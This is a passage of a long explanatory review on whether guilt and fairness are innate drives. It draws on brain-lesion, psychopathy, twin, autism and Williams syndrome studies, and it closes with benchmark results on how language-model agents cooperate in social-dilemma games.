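Brain injury and inheritance leave some people with much less guilt than others. These cases are useful evidence because nobody can rerun human evolution with a different reward function. Byrnes cited such people in his argument with Cannell, and those who reason normally but feel little guilt count against the idea that guilt is a by-product of general intelligence. They don't prove that guilt is innate, because people can also lack something that has to be learned while the rest of their mind works normally.

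Much of the evidence comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, near the midline. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, conclude that this region plays a critical role in thought, emotion and behaviour. The rest comes from people with psychopathy, which *The anatomy of empathy* describes as a disorder marked by callousness, shallow emotion, lack of guilt, antisocial behaviour and impulsivity. About 1 per cent of people have strong psychopathic traits, according to *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others*. In children, researchers measure callous-unemotional traits, which include low guilt, low concern for others and shallow emotion.

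### Guilt after damage in adulthood

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six patients whose prefrontal cortex was damaged in adulthood. Their intellect was intact and they still knew the usual social norms, but their empathy, embarrassment and guilt were severely diminished.

Krajbich, Adolphs and colleagues (2009), in *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt*, tried to measure the deficit. Six patients played the ultimatum game, a trust game and the dictator game, in which the recipient must accept whatever the proposer gives. The comparison group included 20 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and similar IQs. Krajbich and colleagues fitted a model of inequity aversion to everyone's choices, treating dislike of having less than the other player as envy and dislike of having more as guilt.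 The patients gave away less and returned less of the money others had entrusted to them. Under this model, their choices reflected a specific insensitivity to guilt.

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the guilt parameter β measures how much a player dislikes being ahead. A dictator who gives away one point loses that point but narrows the lead by two, so giving is worthwhile only if β is above one half. Taken literally, the formula predicts that a dictator will give either half or nothing. None of the six patients gave half, and their average gift was 9 per cent.

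The same patients offered 40 per cent in the ultimatum game, so they evidently understood that a low offer might be refused. Comparing this game with the dictator game works rather like the last-round test, because the recipient in the dictator game can't refuse. Krajbich and colleagues also found that the patients had normal expectations about what other people would do, so the patients' meanness isn't explained by a failure to predict others.

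*Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage* describes another trust game, in which patients with this damage returned €4.10 on average and healthy people returned €5.72. Guilt about letting a partner down should make a person return more, but so should simply caring how much the partner gets.

Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, studied that kind of concern in 25 patients, a large group for such a rare injury. On each trial, participants could rest and get one credit, or squeeze a handle hard and get up to ten. The credits went to themselves on half the trials and to a stranger they had met briefly on the other half. Patients earned as much for themselves as the comparison groups did, but they earned 27 per cent less for the stranger than healthy people did, and 24 per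 cent less than patients with damage elsewhere. Damage near the midline was associated with less willingness to help, and damage further to the side with relatively more.

The screen showed how many credits the stranger would get, so the patients could know this without reading anyone's emotions. The stranger's gain still affected them less. They hadn't harmed the stranger, though, so in this task they lacked concern rather than guilt.

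Both accounts of guilt in the dispute over innate drives are consistent with people losing both concern and guilt. A group with ordinary concern and regret but very little guilt would count against Cannell, but none of these studies found one. None of the games let a player harm someone by accident and then make amends.

### Anger without guilt

Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage often become irritable and tolerate frustration poorly. In *Irrational Economic Decision-Making after Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, Koenigs and Tranel (2007) offered seven of these patients shares of 10 dollars in the ultimatum game. The patients accepted 62 per cent of the 3-dollar offers, 26 per cent of the 2-dollar offers and 5 per cent of the 1-dollar offers, well below the usual rates.

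If anger explains these refusals, the injury weakened guilt but left resentment intact or strengthened it. A designer could then expect to give an agent one of these motives without the other. But Moretti and colleagues (2009) found that such patients accepted unfair offers at a normal rate when the money was in front of them. Perhaps the patients valued money promised for later less than other people do, and so needed less anger to refuse it.

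### Damage in childhood

Early brain injuries are relevant to whether guilt has to be learned. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999), in *Impairment of Social and Moral Behavior Related to Early Damage in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex was injured before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic cognitive abilities but behaved badly and showed little remorse. Unlike people injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about social and moral problems. *The neurobiology of moral sense* adds that damage before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it.

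*Arrested Development* (Taber-Thomas et al., 2014) compared patients injured in childhood or adolescence with patients injured as adults, using simple moral scenarios. Those injured early were more likely than others to endorse breaking a moral rule or hurting someone for their own benefit. Those injured as adults rejected such acts as often as healthy people did. In the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, the neuroscientist Daniel Tranel drew a parallel with psychopathy but pointed out that a typical psychopath's brain looks normal on a scan.

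These results suggest that children need this region to learn why rules matter, and that people injured later keep what they have already learned. But adult patients evidently stopped feeling guilt after their injuries, even though they kept this knowledge and had felt guilt for decades.

The injury could have removed a learned link between "I let him down" and the displeasure that normally follows, rather than an innate guilt drive. The innate circuits that Byrnes proposes lie much deeper in the brain, and the cortex does the learning. Deleting the network that had learned to predict its caregiver's rewards would have a similar effect on Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent. The patients show that human guilt needs this region, but they can't show how much of that guilt is innate.

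### Psychopathy in the same games

Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman, in *Economic decision-making in psychopathy*, gave the ultimatum and dictator games to 47 men in a Wisconsin prison. An interviewer scored each man on a standard 40-point psychopathy checklist. The 12 men who scored 30 or more counted as psychopaths and the 22 who scored 20 or less as non-psychopaths.

Koenigs and colleagues divided the psychopaths by anxiety into two groups of six men. Theorists attribute low-anxiety, or "primary", psychopathy to an inborn deficit, and high-anxiety, or "secondary", psychopathy to causes such as childhood abuse. The groups didn't differ significantly in estimated IQ. The table includes the brain-injured patients from the earlier studies.

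| | Brain-injured patients | Primary psychopaths | Secondary psychopaths | Non-psychopaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted every ultimatum offer** | 0 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 12 of 22 |
| **Split the money evenly as dictator** | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 16 of 22 |

Primary psychopaths offered 52 per cent of the money when the recipient could refuse and 25 per cent when he couldn't. Secondary psychopaths had almost the same scores for impulsive and antisocial behaviour, but they played like prisoners who weren't psychopaths. A history of antisocial behaviour therefore doesn't reliably predict how someone will divide money with a stranger.

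The difference rests on only six men, though. Among all 47 prisoners, scores on the part of the checklist that covers shallow emotion and lack of remorse didn't significantly predict either gifts or refusals, as one would expect them to. The result for refusals is especially uncertain, because in some other studies people with psychopathic traits accepted unfair offers more readily than usual. The dictator results fit the clinical picture of low guilt better, but they need to be tested in a much larger sample.

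### Capacity or motivation

A person might show no concern for a victim because they can't work out what the victim feels, because they don't bother to, or because they work it out and don't care. The evidence suggests that the reason differs between psychopathy and brain injury.

*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* summarises a brain-scanning experiment by Meffert and colleagues (2013) in which people watched clips of hands being hurt and also had their own hands hurt. In most people, watching pain produces some of the same brain activity as feeling it. Adults with psychopathy didn't show this overlap to a significant degree when they simply watched, but they showed a similar overlap to other people when the experimenters told them to imagine what the person in the clip was feeling.

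The pattern extends beyond pain. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, people with strong psychopathic traits do about as well as others on tasks that tell them to take someone's perspective, but considerably worse on tasks that don't. They seem able to simulate other people's feelings but less inclined to do it unprompted. However, brain activity is an indirect measure, so a scan that looks normal when someone is following instructions doesn't establish that they felt distress, let alone that they would have given anything up to help.

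Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, examined whether patients with damage to this region also avoid empathy. Thirteen such patients saw 40 photographs of child refugees. Before each one, they chose whether to focus on the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. They chose feelings 47 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 37 per cent for healthy people. In a second task, participants chose between judging another person's reaction to a picture and reporting their own, and the three groups again made similar choices.

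The result contradicted Scheffer and colleagues' hypothesis that the patients would avoid empathy. With so few patients, the experiment could have detected only a fairly large difference, and it didn't measure how accurately the patients judged anyone's feelings. It also took place in a quiet laboratory, where such patients often do better than in everyday life.

In *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering* (Beadle, Paradiso and Tranel, 2018), participants overheard a stranger, actually an accomplice of the experimenters, talking about a personal tragedy. Most people then gave more money to a partner they believed was suffering, but patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage didn't. Together with the handle-squeezing results, this suggests that the patients are willing to consider another person's situation but are less motivated to help as a result.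 Scheffer and colleagues likewise suggest that the patients may lack the bodily reaction that normally turns empathy into help.

A designer can mistakenly build an agent that has a penalty for others' distress but rarely estimates that distress, or one that estimates it accurately but has no reward term that uses the estimate.

### What twin studies add

Twin studies estimate how far genetic differences account for differences in guilt and concern. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more, the simplest method attributes the extra resemblance to genes:

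*h*² = 2(*r*ᵢ − *r*ₙ)

Here *h*² is heritability, the share of the variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences, and *r*ᵢ and *r*ₙ are the correlations between identical and non-identical twins. If the correlations were 0.7 and 0.4, heritability would be 60 per cent. Another 10 per cent would come from the environment that twins in the same family share, and the remaining 30 per cent from individual experience, chance and measurement error.

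Viding, Blair and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence for Substantial Genetic Risk for Psychopathy in 7-Year-Olds*, collected teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of twins. They selected the children with very high callous-unemotional scores and attributed about 67 per cent of the gap between these children and the average to genes. The genetic share of serious antisocial behaviour was about 81 per cent in children who also had high callous-unemotional traits and about 30 per cent in those who didn't. Later twin studies have mostly put the heritability of callous-unemotional traits between 40 and 70 per cent.

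Byrnes generally prefers to explain differences in adult personality by differences in the strength of innate drives, partly because of evidence like this. But heritability concerns differences between people, not why anyone has the trait at all. In some groups in Wang and colleagues' Cleanup experiment, all five players had the same reward network. The network couldn't have caused differences in how much they cleaned, so the "heritability" of cleaning within those groups was zero, even though the network was the reason that any of them cleaned. Similarly, a twin study couldn't detect an innate guilt drive that was equally strong in everyone.

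High heritability is also compatible with learning. Suppose some children inherit a low sensitivity to punishment and therefore learn little from being told off. Their lack of guilt would run in families for genetic reasons, even if guilt were learned. Byrnes accepts that genes can work through childhood experience in this way. A heritability estimate also applies only to the population studied. If every child had the same upbringing, heritability would rise, because upbringing could no longer make children differ. And a heritable trait may still change if parents or schools treat a child differently.

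A weakness of the method is that it assumes identical and fraternal twins have equally similar environments. Teachers who find identical twins hard to tell apart may also rate them too much alike, which would inflate the estimate.

### Low arousal, attention and fear

Byrnes tentatively attributes one type of psychopathy, which he calls sociopathy, to chronically low bodily arousal. In his scheme, arousal multiplies all the rewards that depend on other people's feelings, so low arousal weakens both sympathy and the wish for approval but leaves hunger and most other drives at their normal strength. He distinguishes these people from others who receive a similar diagnosis but mainly have a problem with anger.

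In the prisoner's dilemma, a guilt penalty of 1.5 points is large enough to make an agent cooperate in the last round. If low arousal weakens the multiplier and halves the penalty to 0.75, the agent defects in that round. It still cooperates in the first nine rounds against an opponent playing grim trigger, just as the primary psychopaths still made generous offers to people who could refuse.

It is harder for Byrnes to explain why the primary psychopaths refused more unfair offers. Low arousal should also weaken pleasure at an enemy's suffering, which would make revenge less attractive. He could attribute the refusals to a separate drive to be feared, which he thinks may be strong in some sociopaths. That would fit the data, but it adds a second cause to an explanation that had only one.

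Koenigs and colleagues prefer an explanation based on attention. Most people can briefly interrupt what they are doing to consider its consequences. If psychopaths rarely do this, they will act on anger without thinking about what they lose, and fail to notice how their behaviour affects others. This single deficit would explain both the refusals and the small gifts. The brain scans support this explanation, since psychopaths' response to another's pain recovered when they were instructed to attend to it. Byrnes's account is consistent with some of this evidence, because instruction might restore the simulation of a feeling but leave the displeasure as weak as before.

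If the attention account is right, these people's capacity for guilt may be intact but seldom triggered. Intelligence would still not guarantee guilt, but a lack of guilt would no longer be evidence of a missing social drive.

An older explanation is that a child who doesn't dread punishment may never learn to feel uneasy about hurting others. This could account for psychopathy that begins early, but it doesn't explain why adults who have already learned guilt lose it after a brain injury. Lack of fear may also be too narrow an explanation, because people with psychopathy show weaker skin responses to pleasant sounds as well. A calm temperament alone doesn't seem to be enough either. In the prison study, the 12 non-psychopaths with low anxiety had anxiety scores close to those of the primary psychopaths, but their offers and refusals didn't differ significantly from those of more anxious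 non-psychopaths. This is only mild evidence against the fear and low-arousal accounts, because an anxiety questionnaire doesn't directly measure fear or arousal.

A small change to the dictator game could help distinguish between the explanations. Half of the primary psychopaths would spend a minute imagining how the recipient will feel before choosing how much to give, while sensors recorded their arousal. If the attention account is right, their gifts should rise towards the usual level, whereas on Byrnes's account they should stay small unless the exercise also raised arousal.

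## Autism, Williams syndrome and the separability of social drives

Evidence on whether people's social motives are separable also comes from outside clinical groups. Most children come to dislike having less than others well before they dislike having more, and in some societies researchers have found only the dislike of having less.

### Objecting to less and objecting to more

In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter divided food treats between two children, and one of them, the actor, could accept the division or reject it, which left both with nothing. Some divisions gave each child one treat. The others gave the actor one treat and the partner four in about half of the pairs, and the reverse in the rest. They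 measured inequity aversion by how much more often actors rejected the unequal divisions than the equal ones.

In all seven societies, children gave up their one treat to stop a partner getting four. They began doing so by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, and by about 10 in Mexico. Children rejected the larger share only in the United States, Canada and Uganda, where they began doing so several years later.

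Rejecting the larger share is a much bigger sacrifice, since the child gives up four treats to remove a lead of three. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts this only if β is above four thirds, and they assume it is below 1. These children must therefore have wanted something other than a smaller gap, such as following a rule or looking fair.

The dislike of having less than others is so widespread that it is plausibly partly innate, but all children compete for things they want, so they could all learn it too. It may also come from something other than a sense of fairness. Blake and colleagues point out that a child might reject a smaller share to avoid falling behind a rival. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* adds that people sometimes reject a small share even when nobody else's share is at stake, which suggests frustration at getting less than they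 could have.

Culture seems to have a stronger influence on the dislike of having more than another child. Blake and colleagues suggest that Western children may pick up norms of equality earlier, or may want a reputation as good partners. Frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers might explain the result in the Ugandan schools. Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, found that Finnish children as young as 5 would throw something away to avoid having more than another child. The children's choices did not support the evolutionary explanations that people share with relatives, who carry the same genes, or with those likely to return the favour.

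A learned norm can still depend on an innate drive. A child with an innate wish for approval would learn to refuse the larger share where people admire equality, but would have no reason to do so elsewhere. The absence of such refusals in four societies is therefore not evidence that children there lack any relevant drive. These children may also start refusing after 15, the oldest age in the study.

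### What a double dissociation can establish

Suppose one group of people does badly on a test of concern for others but well on a test of working out what others think, and another group does the reverse. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and take it as evidence that the two tests depend on at least partly different processes. The first group's results alone might only mean that the test of concern is harder. But if both tests measured a single ability, the group with less of it should do worse than the other group on both.

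As with guilt lost after brain damage, separate processes needn't be innate, and they needn't be drives either. An artificial agent might neglect its partner because its reward function gives the partner no weight, because it can't detect the partner, or because it hasn't learned that its actions affect the partner.

### Caring about a victim and knowing what others think

Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication and often involves a strong preference for routine. Some autistic people can seem uncaring, as can people with psychopathy, so *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared the two conditions in 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Twenty-one had psychopathic tendencies (conduct problems and high callous-unemotional scores), 21 were autistic, 23 had conduct problems without the high scores, and 31 formed a comparison group.

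The boys rated how strongly they would feel various emotions in situations such as making a quiet girl cry, and how much they would care about the results of attacking another boy. They also heard a story in which a boy hides some chocolate, and had to work out what he and a girl each believed about where it was. Finally, they described cartoons in which two triangles seemed to have intentions, such as tricking each other. The average scores were:

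| | Psychopathic tendencies | Autistic | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected fear (out of 4)** | 2.28 | 3.09 | 2.90 |
| **Expected guilt (out of 4)** | 2.89 | 3.43 | 3.35 |
| **Chocolate story (out of 14)** | 14.00 | 13.20 | 13.93 |
| **Intentions of the triangles** | 12.26 | 11.19 | 13.75 |

When boys imagined attacking someone to get something, those with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less about the victim's feelings than comparison boys did. They also expected to feel less bad about the attack than autistic boys did. The autistic boys' concern for victims was similar to the comparison group's, but they had more trouble with both tests of understanding what others think. Boys who had only conduct problems didn't differ significantly from the comparison group on any of these measures, so behaving badly doesn't by itself imply a lack of concern.

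One half of this apparent double dissociation is weak. Almost everyone answered the chocolate questions correctly, and the autistic boys lost less than one point out of 14 on average. In the triangle test, boys with psychopathic tendencies scored closer to the autistic boys than to the comparison boys, and didn't differ significantly from either group. The difference in guilt wasn't statistically significant either. Jones and colleagues suspect that some boys gave the socially acceptable answer when asked directly about guilt.

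The stories also told the boys how the victim felt, so the autistic boys didn't have to work it out. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* notes that in everyday life autistic people may hurt others without meaning to, because they misread them. Someone who doesn't realise they have upset a friend won't feel guilty about it, but may feel very guilty once the friend explains.

### Being watched

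Byrnes's Approval Reward depends on how other people feel about oneself, so one way to look for it is to test whether people behave better when watched. Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2011), in *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*, had adults make real choices about donating to charity, both alone and in front of an observer. Non-autistic adults donated significantly more when watched, but being watched made no difference to autistic adults. Both groups did better on a test of sustained attention when the observer was there, so failing to notice the observer doesn't explain the autistic adults' result in the donation task. The experiment was very small, with ten autistic adults and eleven others, according to a summary from the medical publisher NEJM.

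*Reputation management* (2013) casts doubt on Izuma and colleagues' conclusion that autistic people cannot take into account what others think of them. In its experiment with 19 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults, the autistic adults again gave no more to charity when watched. But some participants could also give money to the observer, who would later have a chance to give money to them. In this condition, both groups gave the observer more when watched, though the increase was smaller among autistic participants. The autistic participants could evidently consider how they looked to someone else, at least when they had something to gain.

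*Audience effects* (Hamilton and Lind, 2016) describes an experiment in which autistic children spoke more positively about themselves after learning what their audience would like to hear, although they did so less strategically than other children. Hamilton and Lind consider two explanations for why being watched changes autistic people's behaviour less: they may have difficulty working out what observers think, or they may have less desire for a good reputation. Hamilton and Lind lean towards the first because brain scans of people being watched show more activity in regions linked to thinking about others' minds than in regions linked to reward. But those scans didn't compare autistic and non-autistic people, so they can't show why the two groups differ.

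A person who gives the same amount in private as in public doesn't have a weaker conscience. If anything, someone who is generous only when watched would do worse on the last-round test.

The autistic boys in Jones and colleagues' study gave the highest average guilt ratings of the four groups. If guilt comes mainly from Approval Reward, and approval matters less to autistic people, they should feel less guilt than others. The ratings fit Cannell's account better, because in that account concern for the victim and regret are enough to produce guilt. The support is slight, because the boys were imagining situations and nobody measured how they responded to an audience. Byrnes would also question the assumption that approval matters little to autistic people.

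### Giving a fair share and accepting an unfair one

Autistic adults are sometimes more generous than non-autistic adults. In *Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults*, Forbes, Hughes and colleagues (2025) asked 37 autistic and 38 non-autistic adults to divide money between themselves and six other people, from the person they felt closest to down to a stranger. The researchers summarised each participant's choices for each recipient as an angle, with larger angles indicating more generosity.

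Both groups averaged about 40 degrees for the person closest to them. For someone they had met but whose name they couldn't remember, the autistic participants averaged 20 degrees and the others 8. For every dollar the participant keeps above a baseline, the other person gets about 37 cents above it at 20 degrees and about 14 cents at 8 degrees. The autistic group was also more generous to complete strangers, but that difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

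In earlier studies with similar results, one of the two options was always the same equal split, so a participant who liked to repeat choices could look generous. Forbes and colleagues ruled this out by using a different set of divisions for each question. They suspect that autistic people apply fairness norms more consistently, and cite evidence that autistic people follow moral rules less flexibly. But they haven't tested this explanation, and participants who only wanted to increase the two people's combined total might make similar choices.

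Other studies found less generosity. In *Reduced social preferences in autism*, autistic adults gave less to charities that help people than to other kinds of charity, and what they read about a particular charity influenced them less. *Empathy, Theory of Mind, and Prosocial Behaviors in Autistic Children* compared 96 autistic children in Guangzhou with 167 other children. The autistic children gave away fewer stickers in a dictator game, although their measured empathy was no lower. Those better at working out what others think gave more.

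Several studies of the ultimatum game suggest that autistic people resent small offers less, or at least act on their resentment less. *The fair decision-making of children and adolescents with high-functioning autism spectrum disorder* reports that autistic participants accepted 47 per cent of unfair offers and other participants 22 per cent. *Inflexible daily behaviour is associated with the ability to control an automatic reaction* reports similar rates for adults, 43 and 20 per cent. *Highly logical and non-emotional decisions in both risky and social contexts* fitted a model to players' choices and also estimated a lower aversion to inequity in autistic adults.

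Autistic people behave much like everyone else when they propose how to split something. In *Do Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder Share Fairly and Reciprocally?*, autistic children offered a puppet 37 per cent of their stickers the first time and 44 per cent the second, which didn't differ significantly from other children's offers. *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders* also found several studies in which autistic people played the prisoner's dilemma and trust games much as others did. But participants who failed tests of understanding other minds cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma.

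Cannell's explanation of fairness as anger combined with theory of mind could explain why autistic players accepted small offers, since someone who doesn't read a small offer as a slight has less to be angry about. But accepting also pays more than rejecting, so an autistic player might feel just as insulted and take the money anyway. The generosity and the acceptance have so far been found in different people playing different games. If both turned out to be typical of autistic adults, their pattern would reverse the one Fehr and Schmidt assume, in which people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

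### Low interest or strong reactions

In 2012, Coralie Chevallier and colleagues proposed the social motivation theory of autism. According to this theory, autistic children find faces, voices and company less rewarding from early in life. They therefore pay less attention to people and get less practice at understanding them, which partly causes their later difficulty in working out what others think. A reinforcement learning agent could develop in the same way. If its reward function gave little weight to other agents, it would rarely approach them and would learn little about how they behave.

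Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar replied in 2019 that people can look socially uninterested without being so. They discussed other possible explanations for four behaviours that people often interpret as lack of interest: making little eye contact, seldom pointing things out, repeating movements and echoing other people's words. Some autistic people say, for example, that they look away because eye contact is unpleasant or makes listening harder. Many also say that they want friends. This testimony comes only from people able to give it, so it can't show what every autistic person wants, but it is good evidence against a theory meant to apply to all of them.

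Byrnes tentatively suggests that some autistic people avoid others because they react to them too strongly. In his scheme, another person's attention, especially eye contact, causes the arousal that multiplies social rewards. Someone who finds this arousal overwhelming may learn to avoid whatever triggers it. He makes a similar point about other people's suffering, which he compares to rubbish in a park. A person might pick up one piece of litter, but would move to another part of the park if someone had emptied a skip there.

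A designer who keeps increasing an agent's penalty for others' distress, hoping to make it kinder, could end up with an agent that avoids anyone in distress. Suppose an agent loses *p* points of reward because another agent is in distress. It can give up 1 point to help, which halves the penalty, or 3 points to leave, which removes it. Doing nothing is best if *p* is below 2, helping is best between 2 and 4, and leaving is best above 4. An observer who only recorded whether the agent helped would get the same result when *p* is below 2 as when it is above 4.

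The evidence for Byrnes's suggestion is mixed. Hamilton and Lind report that about 30 per cent of autistic people also have social anxiety disorder, an intense fear of other people's judgement, so those people can hardly be indifferent to what others think. In one task in *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum*, autistic children responded negatively to being watched, as one might expect if attention were unpleasant, but the effect didn't differ significantly between autistic and other children. In Izuma and colleagues' study, autistic adults did better on the attention test when watched, so being watched doesn't always overwhelm autistic people.

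Alexithymia, a difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions, makes self-reports harder to interpret. It is more common in autistic people than in others, but many autistic people don't have it. Suppose that alexithymia lowers a person's reported guilt by 1 point and autism has no effect of its own. If half of an autistic group and a tenth of a comparison group have alexithymia, the autistic group will report 0.4 points less guilt on average. A researcher who didn't measure alexithymia might attribute the whole gap to autism. It would also be unclear whether alexithymia reduced guilt itself or only people's ability to report it.

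*Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* describes conflicting results on emotional empathy in autism, with some studies finding less than usual and others as much or more. The results conflict partly because some studies measured compassion, others measured people's own distress at another's suffering, and others combined the two. In Byrnes's view, high distress could itself lead a person to show less compassion.

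### Strong approach in Williams syndrome

Williams syndrome is a rare genetic condition caused by the loss of about 25 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. Many people who have it are strikingly friendly and will start a conversation with a stranger, even in childhood. Most have some degree of intellectual disability, and many find it hard to make and keep friends or to judge whom to trust. They also tend to be anxious, though more often about things like loud noises or future events than about meeting people.

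Wanting company doesn't give people the skills that friendship requires. People with Williams syndrome usually have plenty of social interest and practice, so their difficulties with friendship also weaken the social motivation theory's suggestion that social interest leads to social understanding. Their intellectual disability complicates the comparison, since it might limit what they learn from practice.

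The known genetic cause of Williams syndrome shows that a small difference in the genome can greatly change how someone approaches other people. The difference might make company more rewarding, make unfamiliar faces seem less threatening, or make it harder to hold back an impulse that most people also feel. An engineer could likewise make an agent approach strangers by rewarding contact, lowering its estimate of danger or making it more impulsive, but only rewarding contact would add a social drive.

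We can also infer little about guilt, revenge or fairness from friendliness. Byrnes places the drive to think about and interact with other people in a different brain circuit from Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. If he is right, a person could want company unusually strongly without being unusually prone to guilt. A better test of this than counting how many strangers people with Williams syndrome greet would be to compare how they respond to having hurt someone with how they respond to seeing someone hurt by chance.

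### Other reasons for the group differences

People with identical drives can behave differently if experience has taught them to expect different things. Suppose two people each value someone's approval at 2 points and must give up 1 point for a chance of earning it. One has usually met with kindness and puts the chance of approval at 80 per cent, so giving is worth 1.6 points on average and this person gives. The other was rejected for years at school and puts the chance at 30 per cent, so giving is worth only 0.6 points on average and this person keeps the point. *Reputation management* similarly proposes that autistic people may respond less to an audience because they expect less in return.

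Information or instructions can help to distinguish a missing drive from a difficulty with perception or attention. Autistic boys cared about a victim when a story spelled out the victim's feelings, and adults with psychopathy showed a more typical brain response to pain when told to imagine it. If such help brings out concern, the drive was probably there already; otherwise, the person may lack the drive or may have learned to suppress a reaction that was too strong.

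Generosity also varied a great deal within each group. Forbes and colleagues found the largest difference between the groups in generosity towards the person whose name participants couldn't remember. Even then, if scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen autistic participant would be more generous than a randomly chosen non-autistic one only about 71 per cent of the time.

Some autistic people also have psychopathic tendencies, so they belong to both of the groups that Jones and colleagues compared. An earlier study, cited in their paper, looked at autistic children with antisocial behaviour. Those who also had psychopathic tendencies had difficulty both with concern for others and with working out what others think, while the rest had difficulty only with working out what others think. Jones and colleagues also cite evidence that autistic traits and psychopathic tendencies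 are largely genetically independent.

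## Guilt, fairness and retaliation in language-model agents

A language-model agent that apologises after a mistake may only be copying a pattern from human writing. The learning agents in the earlier experiments had no such pattern to copy, so if they acted guilty, the cause was their reward function or the search that chose it. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of mostly human text, including novels, quarrels and apologies. This is enough for it to write as a guilty, vengeful or resentful person would. Developers then turn it into an assistant in post-training, partly by rewarding some responses over others. Language models can therefore be used to test whether guilt-like behaviour needs a social reward at all, but they are poor evidence about what a reward function can produce.

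### Whether culture can supply social emotions

Byrnes's post *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* concerns a hypothetical brain-like AI whose reward function keeps reshaping its motives. A commenter replied that people learn much of their morality from culture, not from innate social instincts. In the commenter's view, culture partly reflects those instincts, but it also reflects deliberate reasoning and the advantages selfish people gain from cooperating. People can reason their way to a new principle and then learn to feel it. The commenter's example was utilitarian concern for everyone's welfare, which very few people held before the eighteenth century and some now feel strongly. The commenter added that for most of history, people with ordinary social instincts lived beside slaves and rarely objected. The commenter would rather the world were ruled by a being with the morality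 of Claude Opus, an Anthropic language model, than by a randomly chosen human.

Byrnes agreed that language models absorb culture by learning to predict it, but he thinks people absorb it because innate drives make them want to. They particularly copy the habits and preferences of those they regard as high-status. He also argued that every moral movement draws on some innate feeling. Compassion supports utilitarian concern and other feelings support xenophobia, but nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves, because no innate feeling supports it. He added that the advantages of cooperation can help explain the form human cultures take, but they won't make an AI care about people if it doesn't already.

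The history of slavery is consistent with both accounts, because an innate drive that responds only to people who count as friends would also leave someone indifferent to a slave's suffering. The leaf example doesn't show that guilt is innate, because a culture might build guilt out of compassion, as Cannell's account would allow.

They disagree less about today's language models. Byrnes considers these models basically fine and attributes this mostly to their imitation of humans, so a chatbot that seems remorseful doesn't count against his theory of guilt in brains. He expects future models to depend more on reinforcement learning and less on imitation.

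### Cooperation when it pays

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier examples. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. In one-off games, all the newer models defected nearly every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in a public goods game, where it contributed about 20 per cent of the time.

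Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. In the table, 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Added rule | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| **None** | 7% |
| **Same partner for an uncertain number of rounds** | 59% |
| **New partner each round, with a record of that partner's recent games** | 32% |
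| **The same, plus the records of the partner's own past partners** | 23% |
| **A mediator that players can let decide for them** | 70% |
| **Contracts that attach payments to particular moves** | 80% |

After each round, players had a 0.8 probability of playing another with the same partner, so they never knew which round was the last. Fear of retaliation is enough to make a selfish agent cooperate under this rule, as in Rosenstock and O'Connor's version of the game, so cooperation here isn't evidence of guilt.

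The models' written reasoning also suggests self-interest. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort it into 15 kinds of justification. The most common were maximising one's own points and playing an equilibrium strategy, and inequity aversion almost never appeared. But the prompt had told every model to maximise its own points. A person with a strong sense of fairness might follow the same instruction in a game, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would behave without it.

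### Paying a fair share for nothing

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that didn't state the player's goal. In the game, six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability *p*. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round.

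When *p* is zero there is no catastrophe to prevent, so a contribution loses the player money and helps nobody. Four of the five models contributed anyway. The table gives the average contribution at zero risk when all six players were copies of one model:

| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, only own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
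| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
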